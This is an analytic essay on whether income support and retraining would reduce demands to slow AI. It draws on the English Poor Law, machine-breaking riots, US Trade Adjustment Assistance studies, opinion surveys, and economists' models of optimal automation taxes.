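Patents are also a poor measure of what made England unusual. Greif and colleagues point out that England's strength during the Industrial Revolution was in adopting and selling inventions, many of them made elsewhere, and that it was not especially inventive itself. Patents record inventions and where the inventors lived, which may not be where anyone used the inventions. The study covers 581 patents, and one county, almost certainly Middlesex, which included London, had 134 of them in a single period.

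The more promising explanation is that relief made it safer to take risks. About 38% of the 333 leading British and American inventors in one count came from modest backgrounds, and some wealthy innovators lost everything. But AI researchers are well paid and their employers bear most of the financial risk, so a better safety net would probably do less for AI invention than poor relief did for inventors during the Industrial Revolution.

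### Why England and not China?

Greif, Iyigun and Sasson model this safety-net effect by comparing England with China, where extended families called clans supported their poor members. In the model, people repeatedly choose between a traditional technology and a risky one. From one 20-year period to the next, a person's productivity A changes as follows:

log A(next) = log A(now) + μ + ε

Here μ is average growth and ε is luck. The traditional technology has zero average growth, and luck varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.015. The risky technology has a μ of 0.105, or about 0.5% a year, but its luck has a standard deviation of 0.19. Poor people mostly avoid the risky technology because they couldn't withstand a bad result. When someone succeeds with it, the next generation starts with higher productivity, so growth can sustain itself once enough people take the risk.

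In the model, both countries have insurance against bad luck. If n people share independent risks equally, the standard deviation of each person's luck falls by a factor of √n. The typical clan has 288 men, so it reduces risk about 17-fold, and the Poor Law is assumed to do the same. But English people choose their own technology, while clan elders, who are 11% more risk-averse than the young, choose for everyone in the clan.

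In the simulation, that small difference is enough to keep China from taking off. English people all use the traditional technology until the Poor Law arrives. Almost half then switch to the risky technology, and eventually everyone does. In China, too few elders switch to start sustained growth. Clans would have to provide about twice as much risk-sharing as the Poor Law to make up for their elders' caution.

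If this is right, two equally generous systems can have very different effects on technology, depending on whether they give cautious people control over it. A cash benefit for dismissed clerks and a law that lets clerks veto new software might protect the same income, but the veto would slow adoption much more.

The simulation shows only that this could have happened. The authors chose the riskiness of the new technology so that England would stagnate without the Poor Law and take off with it. They also had little evidence about how much risk the Poor Law removed. A 17-fold reduction looks far too large for a system that cost a percent or two of national income and mainly kept people from destitution. In an earlier version of the model, from *Risk, Institutions and Growth* (Greif and Sasson, 2008), an 8% difference in risk aversion was enough to hold China back, and China would have taken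 off if its clans had provided about three times as much risk-sharing. England and China also differed in many other ways, including their political institutions and access to natural resources.

The model also leaves out the cost of relief. This is fairly reasonable for England, because landowners couldn't move their land to avoid the tax, and parishes didn't tax commercial wealth. Innovators in trade and industry could benefit from relief while paying little for it. A compute tax that funded benefits for displaced workers would fall directly on AI companies, so the English result might not carry over even if the model is right about England.

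### The machine-breakers

The most famous resistance to machines came when relief was unusually generous. From 1811, the Luddites, textile workers in the Midlands and northern England, smashed knitting frames and other machines that they blamed for low wages and lost work. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected areas. Relief spending almost doubled in cash terms, from £4.1 million in 1803 to £7.9 million in 1817, but it didn't prevent the Luddite movement, and force at least helped to end it.

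Farm labourers then rose up on a larger scale in the Captain Swing riots, named after the fictional signatory of their threatening letters. Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019) quotes a policy brief by the economists Bruno Caprettini and Joachim Voth, who count 3,000 riots between the summers of 1830 and 1832. Threshing grain by hand had been the main winter work in the countryside, and a machine could do in weeks what had kept labourers busy for months. The rioters destroyed threshing machines and burned farmhouses. They also drove out overseers of the poor, the officials who administered relief, so some of them evidently saw the relief system as part of the problem.

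In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They used newspaper advertisements for farms, among other sources, to locate the machines, and found more riots where farmers had them. But farmers may have chosen machines partly because of how their labourers behaved, so the economists also used the share of heavy soil in each parish to predict adoption. Farmers used the machines especially for wheat, which grows well on heavy soil, and the soil presumably didn't affect labourers' tempers. This comparison also indicated that the machines were an important cause of unrest, though wheat farming may have made labourers' lives harder in other ways.

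Machines led to less rioting where labourers could find other work, and to more where enclosure had already made them poor. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots resembled a wildfire, in which someone will always throw a match and the question is why the forest is dry. *Structural factors or contagion* (Aidt and Leon, 2018) found that the type of agriculture and how well labourers could organise also mattered. The availability of other work may have mattered more than the amount of relief.

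A working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where people rioted. This would be direct evidence that unrest holds back innovation, which Greif and Iyigun's patent data don't provide. But the finding is weak support because the published article's abstract doesn't repeat it.

### Years instead of generations

The English takeoff was very slow by the standards of the AI debate. In Greif, Iyigun and Sasson's model, takeoff means growth of about 0.5% a year, which doubles incomes in about 140 years. Inventors had developed the threshing machine by the 1780s, according to a first draft by Caprettini and Voth (2016), more than forty years before labourers rose against it. When a trade declined that slowly, many workers could finish their careers in it while their children learned something else. If AI replaced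 most clerks within five years, it would affect people in mid-career, and many of them would need support at once.

A rapid increase in claims would also make taxpayers less willing to fund relief. In England, critics called the system unsustainable even though its cost rose by only one percentage point of GDP over 53 years. In 1834, two years after the Swing riots ended, Parliament replaced it with a harsher law meant to reduce the burden on owners of land and houses. Spending was still lower in 1853 than in 1834, despite a larger population. Industrialisation continued, so at least by then it didn't need generous relief.

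Rioters in 1830 could physically break the machines that had taken their work. They were resisting the deployment of machines invented several decades earlier. A clerk who loses a job to AI today can't break the model, but resistance to deployment could still slow work on the next model by cutting developers' revenue.

The clerk can also vote, which few English labourers could do. Relief that kept a hungry labourer from rioting might not change how a comfortable but worried office worker votes, so modern compensation programmes are a better guide to how people would respond to AI. The English case is more useful on timing, because parishes already had a tax they could raise, officials to distribute the money and a legal duty to help when the machines arrived. A government that waited for mass layoffs before creating these might not have them in place until takeoff was over.

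## Do income support and retraining reduce demands to slow AI?

Compensating American workers who lost their jobs to imports seems to have made their communities somewhat less hostile to trade. This is the best modern evidence for the compensation hypothesis, but it may not apply to AI. In the most relevant survey, workers who worried about automation were more likely than others to want it slowed, but no more likely to want better benefits. Compensation programmes have also been slow to pay and have failed to reach many of the people they were meant to help.

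### Sixty years of compensation for trade

President Kennedy proposed Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 to help workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, and the programme ran until 2022. Many politicians saw it as a way to soften opposition to free trade. Any three workers, or their union, could petition the Department of Labor. If an investigator agreed that trade had caused their job losses, they could get income support, training and help with health costs. Some could also get wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when a worker takes a lower-paid job.

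In 1976, American shoemakers asked President Ford for barriers against imports. The government's trade commission agreed unanimously that imports had seriously hurt the industry, and five of its six commissioners recommended tariffs or quotas. Ford refused and instead offered the workers two years of cash benefits and retraining through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). A future president could face a similar choice between restricting AI and compensating the people it replaces.

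Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, tested whether compensating workers who lose jobs to foreign competition affects votes. He matched every petition for this help from 1996 to 2004, covering about 2.1 million workers, with presidential votes in 3,111 counties. In 2004, George W. Bush lost between 0.2 and 4 percentage points in counties where jobs had moved overseas. That came to about 180,000 votes, or one for every 7.1 jobs lost to foreign competition, according to the publisher's summary, *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase with 'off-shoring'* (2011). Bush lost less support where the government had approved a larger share of the affected workers for help.

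The last result fits the compensation hypothesis, but the government didn't approve petitions at random. Places with capable unions or officials may have won more petitions and also been less angry for other reasons. Voting against the president also doesn't necessarily mean wanting trade barriers.

Voters were also much less sensitive to job losses with other causes. Margalit suggests that offshoring gives voters an obvious foreign country to blame. AI might provoke less anger because American companies build much of it, but voters could easily blame those companies and their owners too, since they are famous and very rich.

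Kim and Pelc (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, measured demands for protection directly by mapping where in the United States they came from. After adjusting for trade shocks, they found fewer demands in counties with a history of successful petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). The pattern also held within the steel industry, which makes heavy use of antidumping duties (tariffs on imports that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices). This result is more relevant to AI than Margalit's because it suggests that compensation can replace a demand to stop the change itself.

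Imports hurt shoe companies as well as their workers, so the companies themselves campaigned for protection. But an insurer that replaces its clerks with AI expects to gain, so the clerks would have to resist without their employer's money and lobbyists. If their resistance was weak to begin with, compensation might make less difference to demands to slow AI.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants to abolish TAA, objects that the study counts only antidumping duties, so people may have demanded other kinds of protection instead. Cato also argues that politicians don't seem to treat compensation and protection as alternatives, citing Stephanie Rickard's finding that 70% of the legislators who voted against freer trade also supported more spending on TAA. The Sanders bill similarly combines restriction with compensation. Compensation might reduce pressure from voters without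 making politicians like Sanders less keen on restrictions.

### What happened when the help came late

Balcazar and Lee (2025) separate cause from effect better in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*. The Department of Labor assigned petitions to investigators mainly by workload, and some investigators were much slower than others, so whether a county got a slow one was largely luck. Using 56,777 petitions and 192 investigators, Balcazar and Lee estimated how slow each investigator tended to be and compared the votes of counties with longer and shorter delays.

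Delays helped Donald Trump, who campaigned against globalisation in 2016. In the quarter of counties with the strongest unions, an extra delay of about 100 days raised his vote share by 2.8 percentage points relative to the Republican share in 2008, or 3 points relative to 2012. The effect was weaker where unions were weaker, probably because fewer people heard about the delays.

An extra delay of about 72 days also raised union members' disapproval of the president by 4.4 percentage points and slightly reduced their support for US involvement abroad. It had no significant effect on their views about immigration or trade policy. If benefits for clerks who lost their jobs to AI arrived late, the clerks might turn against the government without wanting to restrict AI. They could still affect AI policy by electing someone who wanted to restrict it.

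The electoral effect was similar whether the investigator eventually approved or rejected the petition. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the compensation hypothesis, in which people accept change because they get money. In these counties, people seem to have cared a lot about whether the government was competent and took them seriously. The study compares fast decisions with slow ones, rather than compensation with no compensation, so it can't show how much resistance TAA prevented overall.

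The number of votes involved is small for a national election but could matter in a close one. Suppose AI eliminated two million jobs and the president lost one vote for every 7.1 of them, the rate in Margalit's study. The loss would be about 280,000 votes. Balcazar and Lee note that Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016 by a combined 107,000 votes.

### Do people who lose work to machines want fewer machines?

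Automation also affects how people vote. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which European workers more vulnerable to automation were more likely to support radical-right parties. Another study found that vulnerable workers in the United States shifted toward Trump. Workers who benefited from digital technology tended to stay with incumbent and mainstream parties.

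Voting for the radical right isn't the same as voting to limit automation, though. *Misattributed blame*, a study of attitudes toward globalisation, argues that people who lose out economically often blame the wrong cause and demand policies that do little to help them. If so, automation could lead to tariffs and immigration limits while AI companies carry on as before. Trump has backed the expansion of data centres, so some of the votes that automation shifted to him may have helped AI development.

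The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in which she told people about the threat of automation. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), this didn't reduce their opposition to globalisation or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for new technology. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was a much bigger risk to jobs. The experiments predate ChatGPT, when the threat may have seemed remote, but they suggest that information alone doesn't readily turn people against automation.

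In late 2018, Gallego and colleagues asked 3,100 workers in Spain whether the government should speed up or slow down the adoption of new technology at work, which is much closer to the question about AI. Among workers not first prompted to think about threats to their jobs, 66% wanted adoption to go faster and fewer than 5% wanted it to go slower.

Support for slowing technology was 28 points higher on a 100-point scale among the workers most worried about technology than among the least worried. Worry had no clear relationship with support for unemployment benefits or social services.

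An experiment within the survey supports the same conclusion. The researchers asked randomly chosen respondents to think about how technology would affect their own jobs, using questions that mentioned both good and bad effects. Among them, those whom a statistical model predicted to be pessimistic became more supportive of slowing technology, but their views on benefits and social services hardly changed.

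One reason may be that the survey's questions on benefits and services mentioned higher taxes, while its question about slowing technology mentioned no cost. Middle-income workers might also have expected to pay for benefits that mostly went to other people. Spanish workers might have answered differently if technology companies were paying.

Other studies have had different results on whether fear of automation makes people want compensation. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told US workers about the risk of job loss in their occupations, which changed how much taxation and government handouts they wanted. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) told people in four countries about the costs and benefits of automation and found that their policy preferences were relatively fixed. *Meeting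 the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, cites research in which workers at risk supported compensation but not necessarily investment in skills. It also cites newer surveys in which people also wanted to slow or regulate the technology.

These studies mostly measure what worried people ask for, while the compensation hypothesis is about what they do once they have compensation. A clerk might demand a ban on AI, then lose interest after learning that she will keep most of her wage for two years.

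No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether income support and retraining reduce demands to slow AI. In a fairly simple test, researchers could promise one random group of office workers two years of generous benefits if AI takes their jobs, promise another group three months of small benefits, and then ask both groups whether the government should slow AI. Even if the promise were hypothetical, the results would be more informative than another survey of how worried people are.

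The closest existing result is from *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), which surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. In an experiment, the prospect of financial incentives improved workers' views of automation. But expecting a bonus for working with a machine is very different from expecting benefits after being replaced by one, and workers who view automation more favourably may still not oppose slowing it.

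A newer experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), was due to run in June 2026. It was designed to randomly assign people to videos and to information about capital, then measure their support for both redistribution and AI regulation. The results should help show whether people turn to redistribution or regulation when their beliefs about AI change, but not what they would do after receiving compensation.

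### Can the programmes deliver?

Compensation can only change people's minds about AI if they get it or trust that they will. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) helped the workers who took part. In The Hill's *China should demand that the US compensate American workers hurt by trade*, Krzysztof Pelc writes that they earned $50,000 more over the decade after losing their jobs than workers who didn't. But he adds that many eligible workers never applied because the process was so complicated.

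Those who did apply often waited months. The law gave investigators 40 days to decide on a petition, but in 2009 they took 153 days on average. The programme's income support could start only 60 days after approval, so the average wait was about seven months. Some officials worried that workers would run out of benefits before they finished retraining.

Better management can shorten the wait. The Department of Labor cut its average processing time from 107 days in 2002 to 38 days in 2003. But the improvement didn't last, and a wave of AI layoffs would produce far more claims than the office's 20 to 30 investigators could have handled. A seven-month wait would also last more than a third as long as the 19-month software explosion in the earlier illustration.

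Administrators of a programme that covers only jobs lost to AI would also have to decide whether AI caused each loss. That would be hard if, for example, an insurer dismissed 100 clerks after buying new software, losing a large customer and moving some work abroad in the same year. Cato argues that Trade Adjustment Assistance damaged support for trade by singling it out as an especially bad cause of job loss. Payments reserved for workers displaced by AI could similarly convince people that AI is taking more jobs than it is.

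The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes a practical case for ordinary unemployment insurance, which already exists in all 50 states. It pays people whatever the cause of their job loss, so nobody has to predict which occupations AI will affect. The article gives the example of radiologists. A decade ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, expected AI to replace them, but they are now more in demand than ever, so a special programme for them would have wasted money.

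Unemployment insurance also has serious gaps. When claims surged during the COVID-19 pandemic, people waited months for benefits. Many workers don't qualify, and people who have never had a job usually can't claim. If young people's employment in exposed occupations is down partly because some graduates never got a first job, then the main compensation programme doesn't cover some of the people AI is most likely to have affected so far.

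Older workers may need different help than younger ones. The Argument cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on the automation of telephone exchanges. Younger people who might have become operators found other work, but existing operators suffered. Retraining or wage insurance could help a 50-year-old clerk move into another occupation, but wage insurance would not help a graduate who has no previous wage to replace.

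### What people want now

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*. Roughly a quarter of Americans each are very, somewhat, slightly and not at all worried about the risk to their own jobs. People under 30 are more worried than average (60% are at least somewhat worried), but also more hopeful than older people that AI will bring broad economic benefits.

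People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to stop it. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people on which policies they would ask politicians to adopt, letting them choose as many as they liked.

| Policy | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Tax AI companies and data centres, and pay the money to all Americans | 39.9% |
| Free retraining for all workers | 37.3% |
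| Easier access to unemployment benefits | 36.3% |
| End tax breaks and other incentives for data centres | 35.9% |
| Link student loan repayments to employment and income | 24.5% |
| Ban the use of AI | 17.7% |
| Do nothing | 8.7% |

More than twice as many people chose the payment as chose the ban. The poll shows that compensation is popular, but not that it would replace demands for restriction. A complete ban is an extreme option, and the list didn't include a temporary pause or a limit on new models, so someone who chose the payment might also want AI slowed.

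Compensation is more popular when AI companies pay for it. Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, found that 74% of voters support a tax on AI companies to fund retraining, 70% support one to fund better unemployment insurance and 59% support one to fund a UBI. The Spanish workers were less enthusiastic about benefits that meant higher taxes. But a tax on AI companies could slow AI, so voters who ask for compensation in this form may get some compensation and some slowdown.

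AI has not been a high priority for most voters. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026) reports that AI wasn't among Americans' top 20 issues in a January survey, although it was rising in importance faster than any other issue. In a Fox News poll where people named their most important issue in their own words, at most 1% named AI.

State labour bills were also fairly modest. Free Systems compiled AI bills from the past three years and found that most of the bills about work limit how employers use AI to monitor staff or make decisions such as hiring and firing. Laws that forbid AI from replacing teachers or therapists are exceptions. Democrats wrote more of the bills on monitoring and automated decisions, while Republicans tended to propose collecting data and planning for changes in the workforce.

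Free Systems predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people blame AI for it. In November, voters backed restrictions on data centres even though unemployment had fallen. Either the prediction was too cautious or, as the article suggests, people oppose data centres mostly because they live near one, which fits residents' complaints.

Voters had many other reasons to reject the president's party, so the midterms are weak evidence that fear for jobs is turning voters against AI. The Democrats' victory still gives power to politicians who are more willing to restrict AI, and they may do so even if few people voted for them for that reason.

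### Why money may not be enough

Some people would resist losing their work even with full pay. *What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed workers about what they value in their jobs and argues that work gives people a lot besides income. It concludes that basic income and similar programmes may be necessary but not sufficient in a large AI shock. TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026) reports a global survey which found that people want jobs rather than a UBI. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* found that Americans prefer a guaranteed job to a UBI because they value work.

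This would explain why the worried workers in Spain wanted technology slowed but were no keener than others on benefits. A slower pace might let them keep their occupation, colleagues and standing in the community, and no benefit can replace all of those. But benefits may still make a difference to people who would rather keep their jobs. The workers who received TAA had also lost their jobs and presumably some of their status, yet people in counties where petitions succeeded made fewer demands for trade protection.

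People may also compare themselves with those who are getting rich from AI. Free Systems expects that in a booming economy with few jobs, voters will be furious about being shut out. A laid-off clerk whose benefits match her old wage might still resent AI if its owners became a hundred times richer. A share in AI companies might reduce this resentment more than unemployment benefits would. Ramamurti found that a plurality of Americans think every citizen should own an equal share of robots and AI systems.

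Free Systems also argues that voters would probably reject a settlement designed by AI companies. The article compares such proposals to a settlement offer made before negotiations begin, and predicts that the public will ask for much more once jobs disappear. On this view, a payment that could reduce resistance if workers had won it through politics could look like a bribe if Anthropic or OpenAI had proposed it.

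Benefits for dismissed workers also do nothing for the larger number who keep their jobs but feel threatened. People judge the economy partly by what happens to their friends and neighbours, so a recession that puts 5% of workers out of a job can change far more than 5% of votes. *Meeting the Coming Wave* points out that an employee can lose power at work long before she would claim any benefit, such as when an algorithm starts monitoring her or a model replaces her professional judgment. The state bills on monitoring and automated decisions may help her more than better unemployment insurance would.

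Retraining avoids some of these problems because it offers a new job as well as money, which may be part of why TAA reduced demands for protection. But it works only while there are other jobs to train for. A clerk can become a nurse if AI has automated only clerical work, but if AI could soon do most jobs, she would have little reason to expect a course to lead to lasting work. The trade evidence comes from an economy in which most displaced workers could find another job, so it is a better guide to the early years of AI than to a period when human labour is no longer needed.

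## When do economists' models favour slowing automation?

Benefits and retraining could affect the pace of AI even if they don't change anyone's opinion of it. A government that wants the best for its citizens has to decide how quickly employers should adopt AI, based partly on what happens to the workers AI replaces. Economists have built several models of this choice. In most of them, it is better to slow automation for a while if displaced workers need years to find comparable work, can't borrow against their future wages and get little compensation.

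When benefits and other payments replace more lost income, the case for slowing automation is usually weaker. A government that followed these models would therefore tend to let AI spread faster if its benefits were generous. But it would rarely slow automation by much, because most of the recommended taxes are 10% or less and shrink over time.

### Insurance and delay as substitutes

Suppose that a person's wellbeing is the natural logarithm of her income. The same percentage loss then hurts everyone equally, so losing a dollar hurts a poor person more than a rich one. If automation cuts a clerk's income from 100 to 60, her wellbeing falls by ln(100/60), or 0.51. If a taxpayer earning 200 then gives her 25, her loss shrinks to 0.16 and the taxpayer loses 0.13, for a total of about 0.3.

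| Situation | Clerk's income | Taxpayer's income | Combined loss of wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 200 | None |
| Automation without help | 60 | 200 | 0.51 |
| The taxpayer gives 25 | 85 | 175 | 0.30 |
| The taxpayer gives 25, but administration uses up a third | 77 | 175 | 0.40 |

Now suppose the government could postpone automation. This would spare the clerk her loss but cost other people 0.35 in lower profits and higher prices. Delay is worthwhile without the transfer, because it prevents a loss of 0.51, but not with the transfer, because it then prevents a loss of only 0.30. If administration uses up a third of the money, delay becomes slightly better again. Insurance can therefore substitute for delay, but only if administrative costs are low enough.

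Only part of the transfer's benefit comes from insuring the clerk against automation. Moving 25 from the taxpayer to the clerk would have raised their combined wellbeing by 0.09 even if she had kept her job, because he is richer. Some economists count this kind of gain as a reason to tax automation, while others exclude it to see whether any case for delay remains.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) defines η as the fraction of lost wage income that displaced workers recover through new jobs, transfers or other sources. Firms over-automate less as η approaches 1, and they stop over-automating when it reaches 1. Retraining and wage insurance raise η, so they reduce the need to restrict automation. If displaced workers ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little, but η has consistently been below 1 in past episodes of displacement.

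### Workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) argues that slowing automation can be justified even if the government doesn't care about inequality. In the paper's model, firms can automate one occupation but not another. Displaced workers must wait for a chance to switch occupations, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and permanently lose some productivity because their old skills don't fully transfer. Their income falls at first and then partly recovers, so they would like to borrow until it does.

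The problem arises when workers can't borrow against their future income. As a simplified example, suppose that automating a clerk's job lowers her income by 40 this year but raises it by 43 next year. At an interest rate of 5%, next year's 43 is worth about 41 today, so the change looks like a small gain. But a clerk who can't pay this month's rent would rather keep the 40 now than gain 43 next year. Firms judge automation by the market interest rate and ignore how badly she needs the money now, so they automate too fast.

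This argument holds only if workers are slow to change jobs and have limited ability to borrow. If they could move immediately, any loss would be permanent and they would have no higher future wage to borrow against. If they could borrow freely, they could cover the temporary loss themselves. Beraja and Zorzi note that language AI tends to affect skilled, higher-paid workers, who can borrow more easily than cashiers or factory workers. Their case for delay may therefore be weaker for software engineers than for clerks.

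Beraja and Zorzi fit a more detailed version of their model to the US economy since 1980, when 56% of workers had routine jobs. Under the best policy, automation takes 22 years to get halfway to its final level, instead of 16. The tax on automation investment starts at about 5%, peaks at 6.5% to 7% after a decade and is close to zero by year 25.

Displaced workers gain as much as they would from a 0.80% increase in consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, leaving an overall gain of 0.20%. In the simpler model, the government can make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else, but only if it also influences how many people change occupation. The detailed model leaves out policies that do this because they often work poorly in practice.

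The size of the gain depends heavily on how the model is built. In the working paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) put it at 4%, 20 times the published figure of 0.20%. The smaller gain is still worth having, but a badly designed tax could easily do more harm than that.

Beraja and Zorzi's evidence on whether social insurance reduces the benefit of slowing automation is mixed. Their detailed model includes progressive taxes and unemployment benefits that replace 40% of lost earnings, and slowing automation still helps. The working paper also reports important gains from slowing automation under generous social insurance. But when they assume that households have less money in easily accessible savings, the gain from slowing automation rises from 0.20% to 0.24%. This is consistent with insurance reducing the benefit, because savings, like insurance, give workers something to fall back on.

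The government could replace the tax entirely with insurance if it could pay displaced workers enough. To help them as much as the tax does, it would have to give the average displaced worker wage supplements worth $19,116, at a total cost of about $1.1 trillion. That is roughly 40 times the long-run value of Trade Adjustment Assistance at its 2022 budget. The comparison favours delay partly because the supplements would appear in the government's budget, while the cost of the tax is less visible because other people bear it through lower wages and dividends.

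Governments can also slow automation without a new tax. Beraja and Zorzi suggest temporarily reducing existing subsidies for automation, or making firms that automate pay severance to the workers they dismiss. Severance would also compensate those workers.

### How long should a temporary tax last?

How long a tax is useful depends largely on how quickly workers leave disrupted jobs. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) model a new technology that gradually becomes cheaper and pushes down wages in some kinds of job. Workers can leave those jobs only when an opportunity comes up. Fitting the model to US routine jobs since the 1980s, they estimate that 2.7% of affected workers moved to undisrupted work each year. At that rate, only about a quarter would have moved after ten years.

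Their formula for the best tax at any moment includes a term for displaced workers and another for everyone else. The term for displaced workers is, in simplified form:

tax = (W / M) × G × E

W is the total wages of people still in disrupted jobs, and M is spending on the technology that competes with them. G is how much more an extra dollar is worth to these workers than to the average person. E is the percentage by which their wages fall when use of the technology rises by 1%.

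Suppose that W is twice M, an extra dollar is worth 30% more to displaced workers, and 1% more automation lowers their wages by 0.1%. This part of the tax is then 2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 6%. If retraining moves half of the workers into better jobs, W halves and the tax falls to 3%. If better benefits instead reduce the 30% to 10%, the tax falls to 2%, even if nobody changes jobs.

For routine jobs, the recommended early tax ranges from 7% to 16%, depending on whether workers can save, borrow and share the risk of being stuck. The tax is highest if workers live from payday to payday. If they can save, the best policy holds automation back entirely for four to five years, giving them time to save and find other work. The government could get a similar result by announcing the technology in advance and promising to introduce it gradually later.

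In Lehr and Restrepo's model, automation without a tax makes workers in disrupted jobs 1% to 3% worse off and other workers 8% better off. The best tax adds two to four percentage points for workers in disrupted jobs, usually turning their loss into a gain, and reduces the other workers' gain by one to two points. The tax's benefits are larger than in Beraja and Zorzi's model, partly because Lehr and Restrepo count a fairer distribution of the gains as an improvement.

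A tax on automation can also encourage people to stay in jobs that will eventually disappear. Lehr and Restrepo find that if slower automation makes workers try less hard to leave, the government should phase out the tax sooner. In some cases it should even subsidise automation later, so that workers expect their current jobs to become less attractive.

When Lehr and Restrepo include the protection that US workers already get from taxes and benefits, the best automation tax is lower and shorter-lived. But when they also let the government make this protection more generous during the transition, it does so only slightly, and the automation tax barely changes. Most people who claimed more generous general benefits would not have lost work to automation, and the taxes needed to pay for them would discourage work throughout the economy.

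Insurance can therefore replace delay much more fully if the government can identify displaced workers. If it could pay them directly at no extra cost, there would be no reason to tax automation in this model. Trade Adjustment Assistance tried to target help at workers displaced by trade, but deciding who qualified took months. A general benefit is easier to run, but much of the money goes to people who weren't displaced, so more of the case for delay remains.

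The case for slowing automation also depends on how fast it advances. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) finds that under gradual automation, the labour market adjusts during the transition much as it does in the long run. When AI advances rapidly, workers can't move quickly enough and the losses are very uneven. Beraja and Zorzi find that slowing automation is more valuable if the wage gap opens faster than it did after 1980. A rapid AI transition would therefore strengthen the case for delay but give governments less time to arrange it.

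### Robot taxes that shrink over time

If workers can't change occupation at all, the justification for a tax lasts until they retire. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models an economy in which robots replace routine workers but make non-routine workers more productive. People choose their skills before they start work, so young people can avoid routine jobs but older routine workers can't leave them (VoxEU summary). The best policy in the model is to tax robots until the current generations of routine workers retire, then drop the tax to zero.

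If the youngest of these workers were 25 and everyone retired at 65, some tax would remain useful for up to 40 years. The model assumes that adults cannot move into non-routine work, but retraining is meant to make that possible, and could shorten this period considerably if it succeeded. The case for a tax also depends on young people being able to tell which occupations are safe, which may be harder with AI than with factory robots.

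In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2019) find that a robot tax is still worthwhile when everyone also receives an equal lump-sum payment, similar to a small UBI, as long as automation is only partial. By slowing automation, the tax can raise the wages of the routine workers who remain, whereas the equal payment gives just as much to the people who benefit from robots.

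Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* studies lasting inequality rather than the cost of changing jobs. In their model, people differ in what they can earn, and the government can tax both income and the new technology. If robots lower the wages of poorly paid workers relative to everyone else's, a robot tax can reduce inequality in pre-tax wages, so less redistribution through the income tax is needed. The reason for the tax still applies after displaced workers find new jobs, because they may still earn less than others.

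MIT's *Should we tax robots?* recommends a small tax, between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, given existing US income taxes. A firm buying a $100,000 robot would pay $1,000 to $3,700. This range already allows for some redistribution through income tax, but we can't tell from it how much a more generous benefit system would reduce the recommended tax.

Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises. The formula from Lehr and Restrepo, who build on this work, helps explain why. As firms spend more on robots and employ fewer of the workers whom robots replace, W shrinks relative to M. The tax then distorts a lot of production to raise the wages of relatively few people, and direct payments may be a better way to help those who lost out.

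### Harms that benefits do not offset

The risk of misuse is a reason for delay that has little to do with lost wages. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a new technology that raises productivity but may be dangerous if people misuse it. Society learns about the danger over time, and sectors can adopt the technology at different dates. The best path is gradual and typically convex, with adoption starting slowly and speeding up as society learns more. Unregulated firms adopt inefficiently if they don't bear all the damage they might cause.

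Faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Suppose that using an AI system brings a benefit of 1 this year, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the system is dangerous. If it is, it will do damage next year equal to five times next year's benefit, and people who have adopted it can't stop in time. A government that waits a year learns whether the system is safe.

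If the system doesn't improve, adopting it now is worth 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 on average, while waiting is worth only 0.9. If the benefit quadruples next year, adopting now is worth 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 and waiting is worth 3.6. Faster progress raises both the future benefit and the potential damage, while waiting still forgoes only this year's benefit of 1. In their appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show that faster progress in the existing technology lowers the maximum potential damage at which a sector should still adopt the new one, presumably because society loses less by waiting.

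Their result gives a direction for policy but not a specific number of years to delay. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, a press account of the work, reports a tentative preference for slower deployment through a tax on machine learning and restrictions in particular sectors. For example, a hospital might have to wait longer than a film studio to use the same model, even if it would be useful to both.

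Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which summarises work by the economist Joshua Gans, argues that delaying AI adoption makes sense mainly if people can discover the harms during the delay. If people can discover the harms only by using AI, waiting achieves little unless the possible harms are very severe. Laboratories found some dangerous behaviour through testing in 2026, so some learning is possible before wide release. Other harms, such as gradual changes in how employees use their judgment, may appear only after many firms have adopted AI.

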